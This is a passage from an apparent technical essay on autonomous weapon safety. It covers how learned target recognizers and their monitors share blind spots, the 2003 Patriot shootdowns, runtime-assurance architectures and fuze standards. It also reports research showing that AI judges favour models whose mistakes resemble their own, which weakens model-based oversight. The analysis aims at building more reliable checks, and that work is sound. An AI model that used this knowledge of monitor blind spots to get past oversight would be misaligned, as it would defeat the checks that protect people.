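Finally, a single development team may carry the same assumption into everything listed above. To help find such assumptions, a second team can write its own list of difficult scenes before seeing the developers' list. Scenes that appear only on the second list are ones the developers overlooked. Both teams may still miss the same scenes, since the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made related mistakes.

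The table applies the checklist to the timber truck, filling in some details that the example left open.

| Shared item | What the engineer finds | Part in the false engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera and preprocessing** | One thermal camera feeds both components | Contributes, since neither receives the colour or fine texture of the bark |
| **Training images** | No snow | Main cause |
| **Labels** | Correct: timber trucks are "other vehicle" | None |
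| **Simulator** | Not used | None, but simulated snow with logs as cold as the ground would hide the problem |
| **Base model** | The monitor uses the recognizer's own features | Main cause, together with the images |
| **Threshold data** | Dry-season images set both thresholds | Small, since slightly stricter thresholds would still let the truck through |
| **Written conditions** | No mention of season | Allows a launch in winter |
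| **Processor and power** | One circuit board runs both | None, since it is working normally |
| **Team** | One group collected the images and ran the tests | Explains why nobody asked about winter |

Better labels would not have saved the driver, because the logs are barely visible in the dry-season images. Adding winter images would fix only this gap, and the monitor would still depend on the recognizer's features when another gap appeared.

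### Shared mistakes in separately trained models

A designer might respond to the table by training a separate model for the monitor. How much this helps depends on how often separately trained models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured for image classifiers, object detectors and language models.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. For each of the 2,145 pairs, it measured how often the two models were both right or both wrong. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if the models had erred independently. Since the models' average accuracy was 75.6%, these figures imply that both models in a typical pair were wrong on about 17% of the images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5%, so the coincident-failure ratio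 was roughly 3.

By the same arithmetic, when one model was wrong, another was right only about 31% of the time. A monitor's coverage could be higher than that, because it only has to disagree with the recognizer, and two models can be wrong in different ways. Still, a second classifier is a much weaker check than its accuracy of around 76% suggests. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) looked at 66 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate a model was, the less there was for weaker models to correct. That makes a small classifier less promising as a check on a large recognizer.

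Those classifiers are now old. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested seven object detectors, some newer and some older, on images from a driving simulator, giving each the same camera view. For each of the 21 pairs, they report the share of objects that both detectors got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. These shares add up to the sum of the two detectors' error rates, from which one can calculate the lowest possible coincident-failure ratio.

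| Pair | Both wrong | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n** (same family) | 15.6% | 3.8 |
| **RetinaNet and FCOS** (same type of backbone) | 8.7% | 3.0 |
| **SSD and YOLOv5n** (different families) | 15.8% | 3.0 |
| **FCOS and SSD** (different families) | 7.1% | 1.8 |

Choosing very different designs can help, since FCOS and SSD were wrong together less than half as often as the two YOLO models. But SSD and YOLOv5n also come from different families, and they had the highest joint error rate of all 21 pairs, so architecture names are a poor guide to which detectors will err together. Even five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4% of the objects, whereas independent detectors that each erred about 20% of the time would all be wrong on roughly 0.03%. These percentages do not transfer to weapons, because they include objects that the detectors overlooked, which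 would not cause a false engagement.

Medical images provide a more extreme case. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) pretrained five network designs on ImageNet, then trained them on five splits of one collection of skin images. Every model misclassified the same 823 images. To estimate how many errors the models would share by chance, the researchers shuffled each model's errors among the images 100,000 times, and usually found between zero and three shared errors. The shared data and pretraining could explain the overlap, but so could images that are hard for anyone to classify.

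The best evidence on whether more capable models err more alike comes from language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if they erred independently. Independent models score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. The averages from Mania and colleagues give about 0.6. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and applied it to 130 language models in five groups of increasing accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models overlapped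 more in their mistakes, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of the rise. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching architectures may not be enough to reverse the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On a second set, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the larger set, a shared developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. The paper also linked accuracy to shared mistakes, and this link remained after the researchers allowed for developer and architecture, so buying the monitor from another company would remove only part of the problem.

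Both studies also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key, which is close to a monitor's job. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The explanation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

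For target recognition, the direction of these results matters more than the numbers. Thermal images of military vehicles are scarcer than photographs or text, so separate teams are probably more likely to use the same collection. None of these experiments tested a monitor that measures how unusual an input is, and they don't establish that better vision models make more similar errors, as better language models do. But they are enough to show that training a monitor separately is not evidence that it is independent.

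### The operator as a monitor

An operator who can stop an attack is also a monitor, so the checklist applies to people too. What the operator sees matters most. An operator who sees only the word "launcher" on a map has no evidence separate from the recognizer's. One who sees the thermal picture relies on the same camera as the recognizer but, unlike the recognizer, did not learn about trucks from the dry-season images.

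*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared errors on distorted images and found that people's mistakes resemble other people's more than they resemble almost any model's. *LAION-C* (2025) measured error consistency between people and vision models at 0.15 to 0.45, compared with about 0.6 between ImageNet classifiers. The image sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person looking at the picture is a more independent check than a second network.

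But a person cannot recover information that the picture does not contain. Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of their difficult skin images and 80 easy ones that every model had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the easy ones. They had not trained on the models' dataset, so the images themselves, some of which were blurred, must account for much of the difficulty. Similarly, an operator who has seen timber trucks in winter might recognize the logs at close range, but not if the whole truck covers a dozen pixels.

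### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so the two shootdowns were 18% of the total. Patriot's computer classified aircraft and missiles using programmed criteria, not a recognizer trained on images, but its crews acted as a monitor because they received its classification and could decide not to fire.

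The better documented case involved a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, based on its flight path and other characteristics. These included the lack of a reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal, received no reply, and fired.

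The missing reply was therefore a common cause, because it helped the computer reach the wrong classification and removed the evidence that would have made the crew doubt it. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit did not display the fault. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

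Other things went wrong separately. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have fitted the known Iraqi threat much more closely. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats and too little on false alarms. The published flight procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery also had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. These last two failures may have been connected, since the inquiry believed the poor link to headquarters might have made the codes harder to get.

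The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's statement that the IFF failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British account is more useful to a designer because it also addresses why a silent transponder and an ordinary descent were enough to make an aircraft look like a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

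On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, and the centre prepared one of the batteries to launch. The centre's staff seemed to have two separate sources, but both were Patriot batteries, and the staff based their own decision on those reports. The case shows how little agreement between two similar systems proves. An obvious suspicion is that the batteries shared a flaw in classification, but the public summary of the investigation gives no reason for the misidentification.

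The crews and the software also shared assumptions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the crews' training to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

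The Army had also received warnings. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but this was never included in operators' training. The Defense Science Board says the encrypted IFF mode had already performed poorly in many exercises. A crew that knew about both weaknesses would have had some reason to question a missile symbol with no IFF reply.

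The board recommended giving operators more control and better information about the surrounding airspace. The Tornado case suggests that more control would achieve little without better information. The crew could already have held their fire, but MIT Technology Review describes their screen as showing the computer's conclusions as icons, and their one separate check depended on the same broken transponder.

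## Placing a checker over a learned component

The Patriot crews had a veto but little reliable information to base it on. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and automated driving have long worked on how to give one component a veto over another so that the veto still works when the second component fails. Their usual answer is the doer/checker pattern, in which a complex doer does the job and a simpler, better assured checker can veto its output. In a weapon, the recognizer is the doer and the monitor is the checker.

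The pattern is attractive because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe. If the checker stops every dangerous output, engineers don't need that proof and can put most of their effort into the checker, which is small.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, applies this pattern to control systems. Its original purpose, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Two controllers run side by side. One performs well but comes with no guarantee, while the other is simple and conservative. Designers calculate the recovery region in advance, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine out of danger. A monitor then repeats a short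 loop:

1. Read the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. Compare that state with the edge of the recovery region.
3. Leave the complex controller in charge if the machine is inside the region.
4. Hand over to the simple controller if it has reached the edge.

In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a sophisticated flight controller alongside a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

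For a munition, the recovery region depends mainly on the time left before impact. If the munition needs three seconds to pull out of a dive, a veto two seconds before impact is too late. The monitor has to issue any veto earlier, when the target is farther away and covers fewer pixels.

Simplex is one instance of runtime assurance, a broader approach that Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) describe as an emerging way to allow machine learning in aircraft. The standards body ASTM International (2021) covers it in standard F3269, whose worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the draft of the current edition, which some of them helped write. The table matches the parts described in the standard to those of the invented munition.

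| Part | Job in the standard | In the munition |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex function** | Does the task, without full assurance | Recognizer |
| **Input manager** | Checks incoming data before the assured parts use them | Confirms that camera frames are fresh and complete |
| **Safety monitor** | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses the response | Inhibition monitor |
| **Switch** | Passes on either the normal output or the recovery output | Control logic that permits the dive |
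| **Recovery function** | Keeps the whole system in a safe state | Keep circling, or ditch in a set area |

The safety monitor can override the complex function and may later return control to it. It can monitor either the function or only the aircraft's behaviour. Every part except the complex function needs the level of assurance required for the whole task. If a wrong output could be catastrophic, a monitor built to an ordinary commercial standard is not good enough, however simple it is.

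The standard's most useful idea for weapons is that monitors and recovery functions must cover every condition in which the system is allowed to operate. Designers list the conditions in which the complex function is supposed to work. For each, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The munition has no monitor that can detect the recognizer's errors in snow, so this rule would forbid launching it in snow.

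Recovering from a veto is easier for most weapons than for aircraft, because a munition can usually just not attack, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. One exception is a ship's last defence against an incoming missile, where a mistaken veto could kill the crew.

### How a checker loses its veto

The case for leaving the doer unassured depends on the checker being simple enough to analyse, separately assured, correctly informed, and impossible for the doer to override.

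*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains how designers can give up the last condition without noticing. A simple checker usually blocks more than it needs to. In a driverless car, it might keep a wide margin around obstacles and so stop the car from entering a narrow alley. To avoid this, designers let the doer override the checker, but a malfunctioning doer can then cancel a correct veto. In the munition, the equivalent would be a rule, added after complaints about false inhibitions, that a launcher score above 0.97 overrides the monitor, and a timber truck in snow may well score that high.

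A less obvious version gives the checker control only when the doer reports a fault or stops sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. Koopman and his co-authors point out that a timer can keep the heartbeat going after much of the software has crashed. Even when the doer genuinely passes a health check, the result shows only that it is working as designed, so the recognizer that mislabels the timber truck would still pass.

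Something similar happened on an Airbus A340 in February 2005, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to raise the alarm.

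Koopman and his co-authors suggest testing such designs by asking whether a malicious doer that knew every detail of the system could cause harm. If it could, the doer is safety-critical after all and needs the same assurance as the checker. The munition fails this test. Its monitor measures features from the recognizer's own network, so a malicious recognizer could supply launcher features for any object. A gap in the real network's training data had the same result.

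### Where the checker runs

Separating the doer from the checker also takes suitable hardware. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network in one isolated part of a chip. They put the monitor, the backup controller and the software that reads the sensors and drives the motors in another, so the network can act only through the protected part. They tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. This separation protects the monitor from crashes and cyberattacks on the network's side, but a failure of the whole chip would disable both the network and the monitor.

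*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a design tool that simultaneously chooses a safety pattern and the processors to run it on. It distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a failing component, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or tools. Its catalogue includes these doer/checker patterns and lists the IEC 61508 safety integrity levels for which each is acceptable, with 4 being the strictest.

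| Pattern | Where the checker runs | Levels | Faults it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker beside the doer** | Same processor core | 1–2 | Systematic |
| **Checker on another core** | Different core | 1–2 | Random hardware |
| **Diverse checker** | Different card and type of core | 1–2 | Both |
| **Isolated high-integrity checker** | Different card | 3 | Random hardware |
| **Two checkers that also check each other** | Separate cards, different types of core | 3–4 | Both |

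The first two patterns differ only in where the monitor is placed, so a block diagram with a box marked "monitor" does not show which faults the monitor covers.

Moving the munition's monitor off the recognizer's circuit board would not protect the timber truck's driver, because a season missing from the training images would be a fault on any processor. Among systematic faults, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's tool covers only those that differ between processor types, their programming tools or algorithms. They explicitly exclude design faults that reappear in every implementation, as this one would. The tool also calculates no failure rates. It generates safety arguments, but its automatic checks support only 49 to 62% of the lowest-level claims in them, and engineers have to support the rest some other way.

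### What the checker may take from the doer's side

Safety standards traditionally bar a checker from using the learned component's output, which can make the checker less effective. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) worked out when a designer can relax this rule. Their example is a driverless car with a learned obstacle detector and a simpler, verifiable detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The simpler detector triggers the brakes if the learned one misses an obstacle.

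They draw the system as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first, so faults can travel along it. Whether the checker may use a learned function depends on where that function stands relative to the one being checked:

- **Upstream**, if the checked function depends on it. The checker must not use it.
- **Downstream**, if it depends on the checked function. They exclude this case because it creates a loop that their analysis cannot handle.
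- **Independent**, if no path of arrows connects the two. The checker may use it.

The mathematics of the upstream case is short. Let $f_1$ be the probability that an error in the checked detector leads to a dangerous action when nothing stops it, and $f_3$ the probability that an upstream fault also corrupts the checker. In the original design the checker takes nothing from upstream, so in the model it always catches the detector's error and the probability of a dangerous action is zero. If the checker uses the faulty upstream function too, then

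$$P(\text{dangerous action} \mid \text{detector and upstream function both faulty}) = f_1 f_3$$

and the guarantee is gone.

The munition's monitor breaks this rule by using the recognizer's features. If a launcher label always leads to an attack unless the monitor intervenes, $f_1$ is 1. The monitor's 90% miss rate in snow then corresponds to $f_3$.

Lane detection is the independent function in the car. With it, the checker brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores any farther to the side. In ten simulated runs past an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the older design completed the route once and the new one seven times, and neither collided. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, and both safety designs stopped the car every time. Lane detection reduced the car's equivalent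 of false inhibitions without adding collisions, at least in these simple scenes.

But "independent" here means only that neither component feeds the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent although they use the same sensor data. The guarantee covers cases in which only the obstacle detector fails, and the tests assume correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. The rule would allow the munition's monitor to use a separate network to classify the ground, so that it could block attacks in unfamiliar terrain. If that network had also learned from the dry-season images, it might label snow as pale sand, and the monitor would permit the attack. A weapon designer should treat the condition as a minimum and still go through the list of shared data and sensors.

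### The "possibly perfect" checker

If the checker really is simple, there is a way around the problem that failure rates do not multiply. Littlewood and Rushby developed it after one of them helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might contain no design faults and therefore never fail because of one.

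They therefore replace the question of how often the checker fails with the question of how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one input on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if the doer fails and the checker is imperfect, since a perfect checker would catch the error.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect checker, namely that it fails every time the doer does.
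3. Whether the checker is imperfect is a fact about the checker as a whole, and it is the same for every input. The doer's failure on one particular input therefore does not make it any more likely.

Because of the third step, the two probabilities can be multiplied:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{doer fails}) \times P(\text{checker is imperfect})$$

The covariance term that spoiled the earlier calculation no longer appears. Hard inputs no longer matter, because a perfect checker handles them and step 2 already assumes that an imperfect one fails on them.

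The two components may still share a sensor or a mistaken requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for common causes. In their example, the doer fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that the checker is imperfect is 1%, and $C$ is one in 100,000:

$$0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00002$$

The system therefore fails at most about once in 50,000 demands. If engineers improved the doer's failure rate and the checker's chance of imperfection to one in 10,000 each, the product would shrink to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because $C$ would not change. If a weapon's recognizer and monitor share a camera, $C$ could easily be the largest term.

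Assessors judge the 1% from evidence such as proofs, analysis and failure-free tests. In the example, there is a 99% chance that the checker never fails and a 1% chance that it can fail, possibly every time it is needed. The 1% is not the share of inputs on which the checker fails. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for well-analysed software, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

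This argument is of almost no use for a learned monitor. A single miss in testing proves that a monitor is imperfect, and the munition's monitor misses 4.7% of errors on average, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound is then one false engagement in 100 encounters, the same as the rate for the recognizer alone. In the example, the monitor does reduce the actual rate slightly, to one in 138, but only testing the two together can show this.

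A learned monitor that had never missed in testing would be in only a slightly better position. A long run without failures is good evidence of a low failure rate, but to claim perfection, engineers would normally also need to analyse how the monitor works and prove that it meets a specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that formal methods can certify some narrow properties of neural networks but do not scale to large ones.

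### A target has no simple specification

Even a checker that works perfectly checks only what its designers specified. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, lost their main displays while trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the displays.

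Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" cannot apply to the match between a written property and the real event it stands for. The match is better in some situations than in others, so designers can only measure its reliability. Even flawless code for checking that an object's features lie close to those of known launchers would still permit the attack on the timber truck.

A recognizer's checker has to check whether the object is a valid target. The National Academies note that it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car. "Military target" is harder still to specify, because whether a truck is one can depend on who is using it and what for, which may not be visible.

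Chow and colleagues want a driverless car's monitor to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), honest (intervening only when necessary) and sound (preventing harm in a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sound, and one that never brakes is verifiable and honest. But a monitor that is both honest and sound has to interpret the scene about as well as the main system, which makes it too complex to verify.

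In a weapon, a dishonest monitor blocks attacks on valid targets, and an unsound one fails to block attacks on the wrong objects. A monitor complex enough to tell timber trucks from launchers in any weather is a second recognizer, so the evidence on shared mistakes applies to it.

### Checking only what can be specified

One response is to have the monitor check simpler things than the target's identity, which it can do without a learned component. The rover in the experiments by Nesti and colleagues has a monitor that limits its speed and how close it gets to obstacles. The German Aerospace Center has designed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area, to keep it away from towns.

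The verifiable detector in *Synergistic Simplex* is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the guarantee doesn't cover identifying what the obstacle is.

Some possible checks for the munition, with invented limits, would have these effects:

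| Permit only if | Would stop | Timber truck in snow |
|---|---|---|
| **The aim point is in the approved area** | Attacks on towns outside the area | Permitted |
| **The object is 7 to 12 metres long** | Attacks on cars and large buildings | Permitted |
| **The object is slower than 100 km/h** | Attacks on low-flying aircraft | Permitted |
| **The camera frame is under 0.1 seconds old** | Attacks based on a frozen image | Permitted |
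| **The air is warmer than 5 °C** | Attacks in most snow and frost | Blocked |

The aim point is a good thing to check because it depends on where the munition is heading, regardless of the recognizer's label. Vehicle length is a worse check than it looks because the monitor needs the vehicle's outline to measure it. If that outline comes from the recognizer, the monitor is still relying on the recognizer's output.

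Only the thermometer protects the driver, because it restricts the weapon to validated conditions, even though it measures nothing about the truck. In the invented figures, a rule that blocked every engagement in snow would cut false engagements from one in 138 encounters to about one in 17,000. The rule would also make the weapon useless in winter, and it exists only because someone had already found the gap in the images. A learned detector of unfamiliar conditions might reveal gaps that nobody had listed, but the National Academies warn that such a detector makes errors of its own.

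Koopman and his co-authors object to partial checkers because the designer still has to trust the doer with whatever the checker does not cover. This is a fair objection to calling the recognizer "not safety-critical" once the munition has a geofence, but the geofence is still worth including because it prevents some of the worst attacks and has few drawbacks.

### Making the recognizer supply evidence

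Chow and colleagues propose a different solution, certified control, which uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The car's main software must give the monitor a certificate containing the action it proposes, selected sensor readings and, where needed, the conclusion those readings are meant to support. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software cannot forge them. The monitor only checks the certificate against rules that the designers have justified in advance, and does not interpret the scene itself.

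To certify that the lane ahead is clear in falling snow, the software selects lidar points from beyond the stopping distance and leaves out reflections from snowflakes. The monitor checks that the points span the lane without large gaps. In a test on a model car, with confetti as snow, the monitor accepted the certificate. The researchers then altered the software so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles, using plastic cables as the obstacles. The missing points left a gap, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produced the certificate.

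This works because the main software cannot leave out contrary evidence without leaving a gap. The same effect seems hard to get for identity. A certificate for a launcher might contain the signed thermal image and the claimed positions of the engine, cab and tubes. The monitor could check that there are warm edges at those positions and that the tubes are straight, equally thick and evenly spaced. Logs usually don't meet that description, so the check might well catch the timber truck in a sharp image. But the recognizer selects the features that suggest a launcher, and it can omit the stakes and the cut ends of the logs without leaving a gap. A monitor that searched the image for such contrary evidence would itself be doing recognition.

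The researchers' experiment with lane markings is closer to the problem of identity. The monitor checks that the claimed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. It caught several errors by openpilot, a driver-assistance system, but it also rejected certificates when paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Chow and colleagues consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one, because a lane marking is a social convention rather than a physical obstacle. They accept that a streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier could pass both tests. To prevent this, they require lidar points showing that the line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate.

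Whether a truck is a military target also depends partly on convention and on how the truck is used. Certified control could still help in a weapon by requiring the recognizer to output specific claims, some of which a small program can refute. It would not help if the camera cannot show whether the truck is a target, since a signature proves only where an image came from.

### Using several checkers

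If no single checker is good enough, a designer can add more. F3269 allows several monitors, and the strictest doer/checker pattern in SafeDSE uses two. How much the extra checkers help depends on how the designer combines them and what they share.

Three learned monitors might each miss 90% of the recognizer's errors in snow. If any one of them can block the attack and their misses are independent, together they miss 73%. If all three have the same blind spot, they still miss 90%. A majority vote would miss 97% even if the misses were independent, which is worse than a single monitor, because voting helps only when each voter is usually right. Giving every monitor a veto avoids this problem but can block more valid engagements. Three monitors that each block 5% of them could together block up to 15%.

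Combining several imperfect learned checkers also does not produce one that might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby's argument therefore does not apply to them, and the designer still has to measure joint failures.

F3269 gives a better reason to have several monitors, since each can cover different operating conditions. The munition could have one small program for the approved area, one for stale frames and one for cold weather, each with its own veto. Engineers could analyse these thoroughly enough to claim that each is probably perfect at its own narrow task. A learned monitor could run alongside them to catch some errors that no written rule describes. For each condition, the designer should credit the learned monitor only with the share of recognizer errors it has blocked in tests.

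## What weapon safety rules and AI standards require

Weapons engineers are already this cautious about one component, the fuze. A fuze keeps the warhead from exploding during storage, transport and launch, then arms it (makes it able to explode) and sets it off at the target. The rules for autonomous weapons and for AI are much newer than fuze rules and far vaguer about what a safety component may share with the system it guards.

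### Two locks that open for different reasons

*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a US Army briefing, attributes most fuze safety requirements to the deaths of soldiers and civilians. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off by accident. Fuzes of the Second World War were the first whose arming had to depend on two independent environments, meaning physical conditions that a munition meets during launch or flight. This rule is now part of the American standard MIL-STD-1316, whose revision F dates from 2017.

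In an artillery shell, for example, the force of firing can open one lock (a setback lock) and the spin from the grooved barrel can open another. Dropping the shell on concrete might jolt the setback lock open, but won't spin the shell fast enough to open the other.

Janow, then chair of the Army Fuze Safety Review Board, presented the draft of revision F in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012). The draft requires at least two independent safety features. Designers must also minimize the potential for common-cause failures, such as heat disabling two components at once. The fuze may arm only after sensing the conditions of launch or deployment, and the logic that controls arming may serve no other function. Electronic fuzes with no physical barrier between the first explosive element and the rest need at least three switches between the energy source and the detonator,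 and at least two separate logic devices to control them.

The board's own guidance is stricter about what counts as independent. As Janow, in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, explains, the failure or subversion of one safety feature must not affect the other, and the two must also sense different environments. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different. The physics makes the reason fairly clear:

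$$v(t) = v(0) + \int_0^t a(s)\,ds$$

Velocity is accumulated acceleration, so one push that is strong and long enough triggers both sensors. The board would also reject two physically separate setback locks, except in multi-stage rockets, where each lock can respond to a different stage within a set time window.

The munition's monitor has the same problem as the second setback lock. The monitor and the recognizer calculate different numbers, but both calculations depend on the heat pattern that reaches the same camera. A fuze board that applied its own rule would count the two as one safety feature.

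The guidance also recommends using environments over events inside the munition, such as the release of the control surfaces or a "good guidance" signal from the munition's own electronics. If designers can't easily sense a second environment, they can use an event, but they should add logic such as a time window in which it must occur. A high score from the recognizer resembles a "good guidance" signal, since both are the munition's assessment of its own performance.

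### The numerical limits

MIL-STD-1316 also sets limits on failure. Redington lists these for launched munitions, where "functioning" means that the fuze sets off the explosive.

| Failure | Before launch | Before leaving the launch tube | Before safe separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unintended arming** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Unintended functioning** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | As low as practical |

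The board sets the safe separation distance from the launch crew at the point where the crew has a one in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin.

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of how the failures of individual parts combine into an accident, to show that a weapon meets the limits. If an accident requires two parts to fail, they multiply the two failure probabilities. For two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times, the calculated rate is one in a million, which just meets the limit that applies before launch.

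The same multiplication gave a badly wrong answer for the munition in snow, and it can do so for fuzes too. Suppose some impact opens both locks once in 100,000 times. The true failure rate is then about one in 91,000, eleven times the limit. Making each lock ten times more reliable would only lower the rate to about one in 100,000. The common-cause clause therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the locks.

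The multiplication is easier to defend for a fuze because engineers can reproduce most of the conditions it might face. Janow's list of tests includes drops from 1.5 metres, jolting, tumbling, salt fog, humidity, vibration and sudden temperature changes. The draft of revision F also requires "subverted safety testing", in which engineers presumably disable one safety feature on purpose and check whether the others still work.

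The board used evidence of this kind to accept a design that broke its rules. Some newer shells burst in the air at a point the gunner selects, often after flying over friendly troops. One design had a setback lock but, instead of a spin lock, a small tab that a piston with stored energy had to shear off. Janow concedes that the tab was a block rather than a lock and that stored energy went against another aim of the standards. The board accepted the design after rigorous tests of the tab, including jolting and tumbling with the setback lock missing. It also had historical evidence that such pistons do not fire without the right signals, and it judged that any credible accident would still require two failures.

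Breaking one of a fuze's locks by hand is a fair test only because, in a well-designed fuze, whatever breaks the first lock doesn't tend to weaken the second. The equivalent test for a weapon's target recognizer and monitor is to make the recognizer label every object "launcher". This measures the monitor's average miss rate, but not its miss rate on the recognizer's real errors, which may be higher if the two share blind spots.

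### No credit for software

Redington reports that, under board guidance, engineers should assign software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100% in a fault tree. They can then leave the software's inner workings out of the analysis, provided that a reliable physical part still blocks the accident and the total probability meets the limit.

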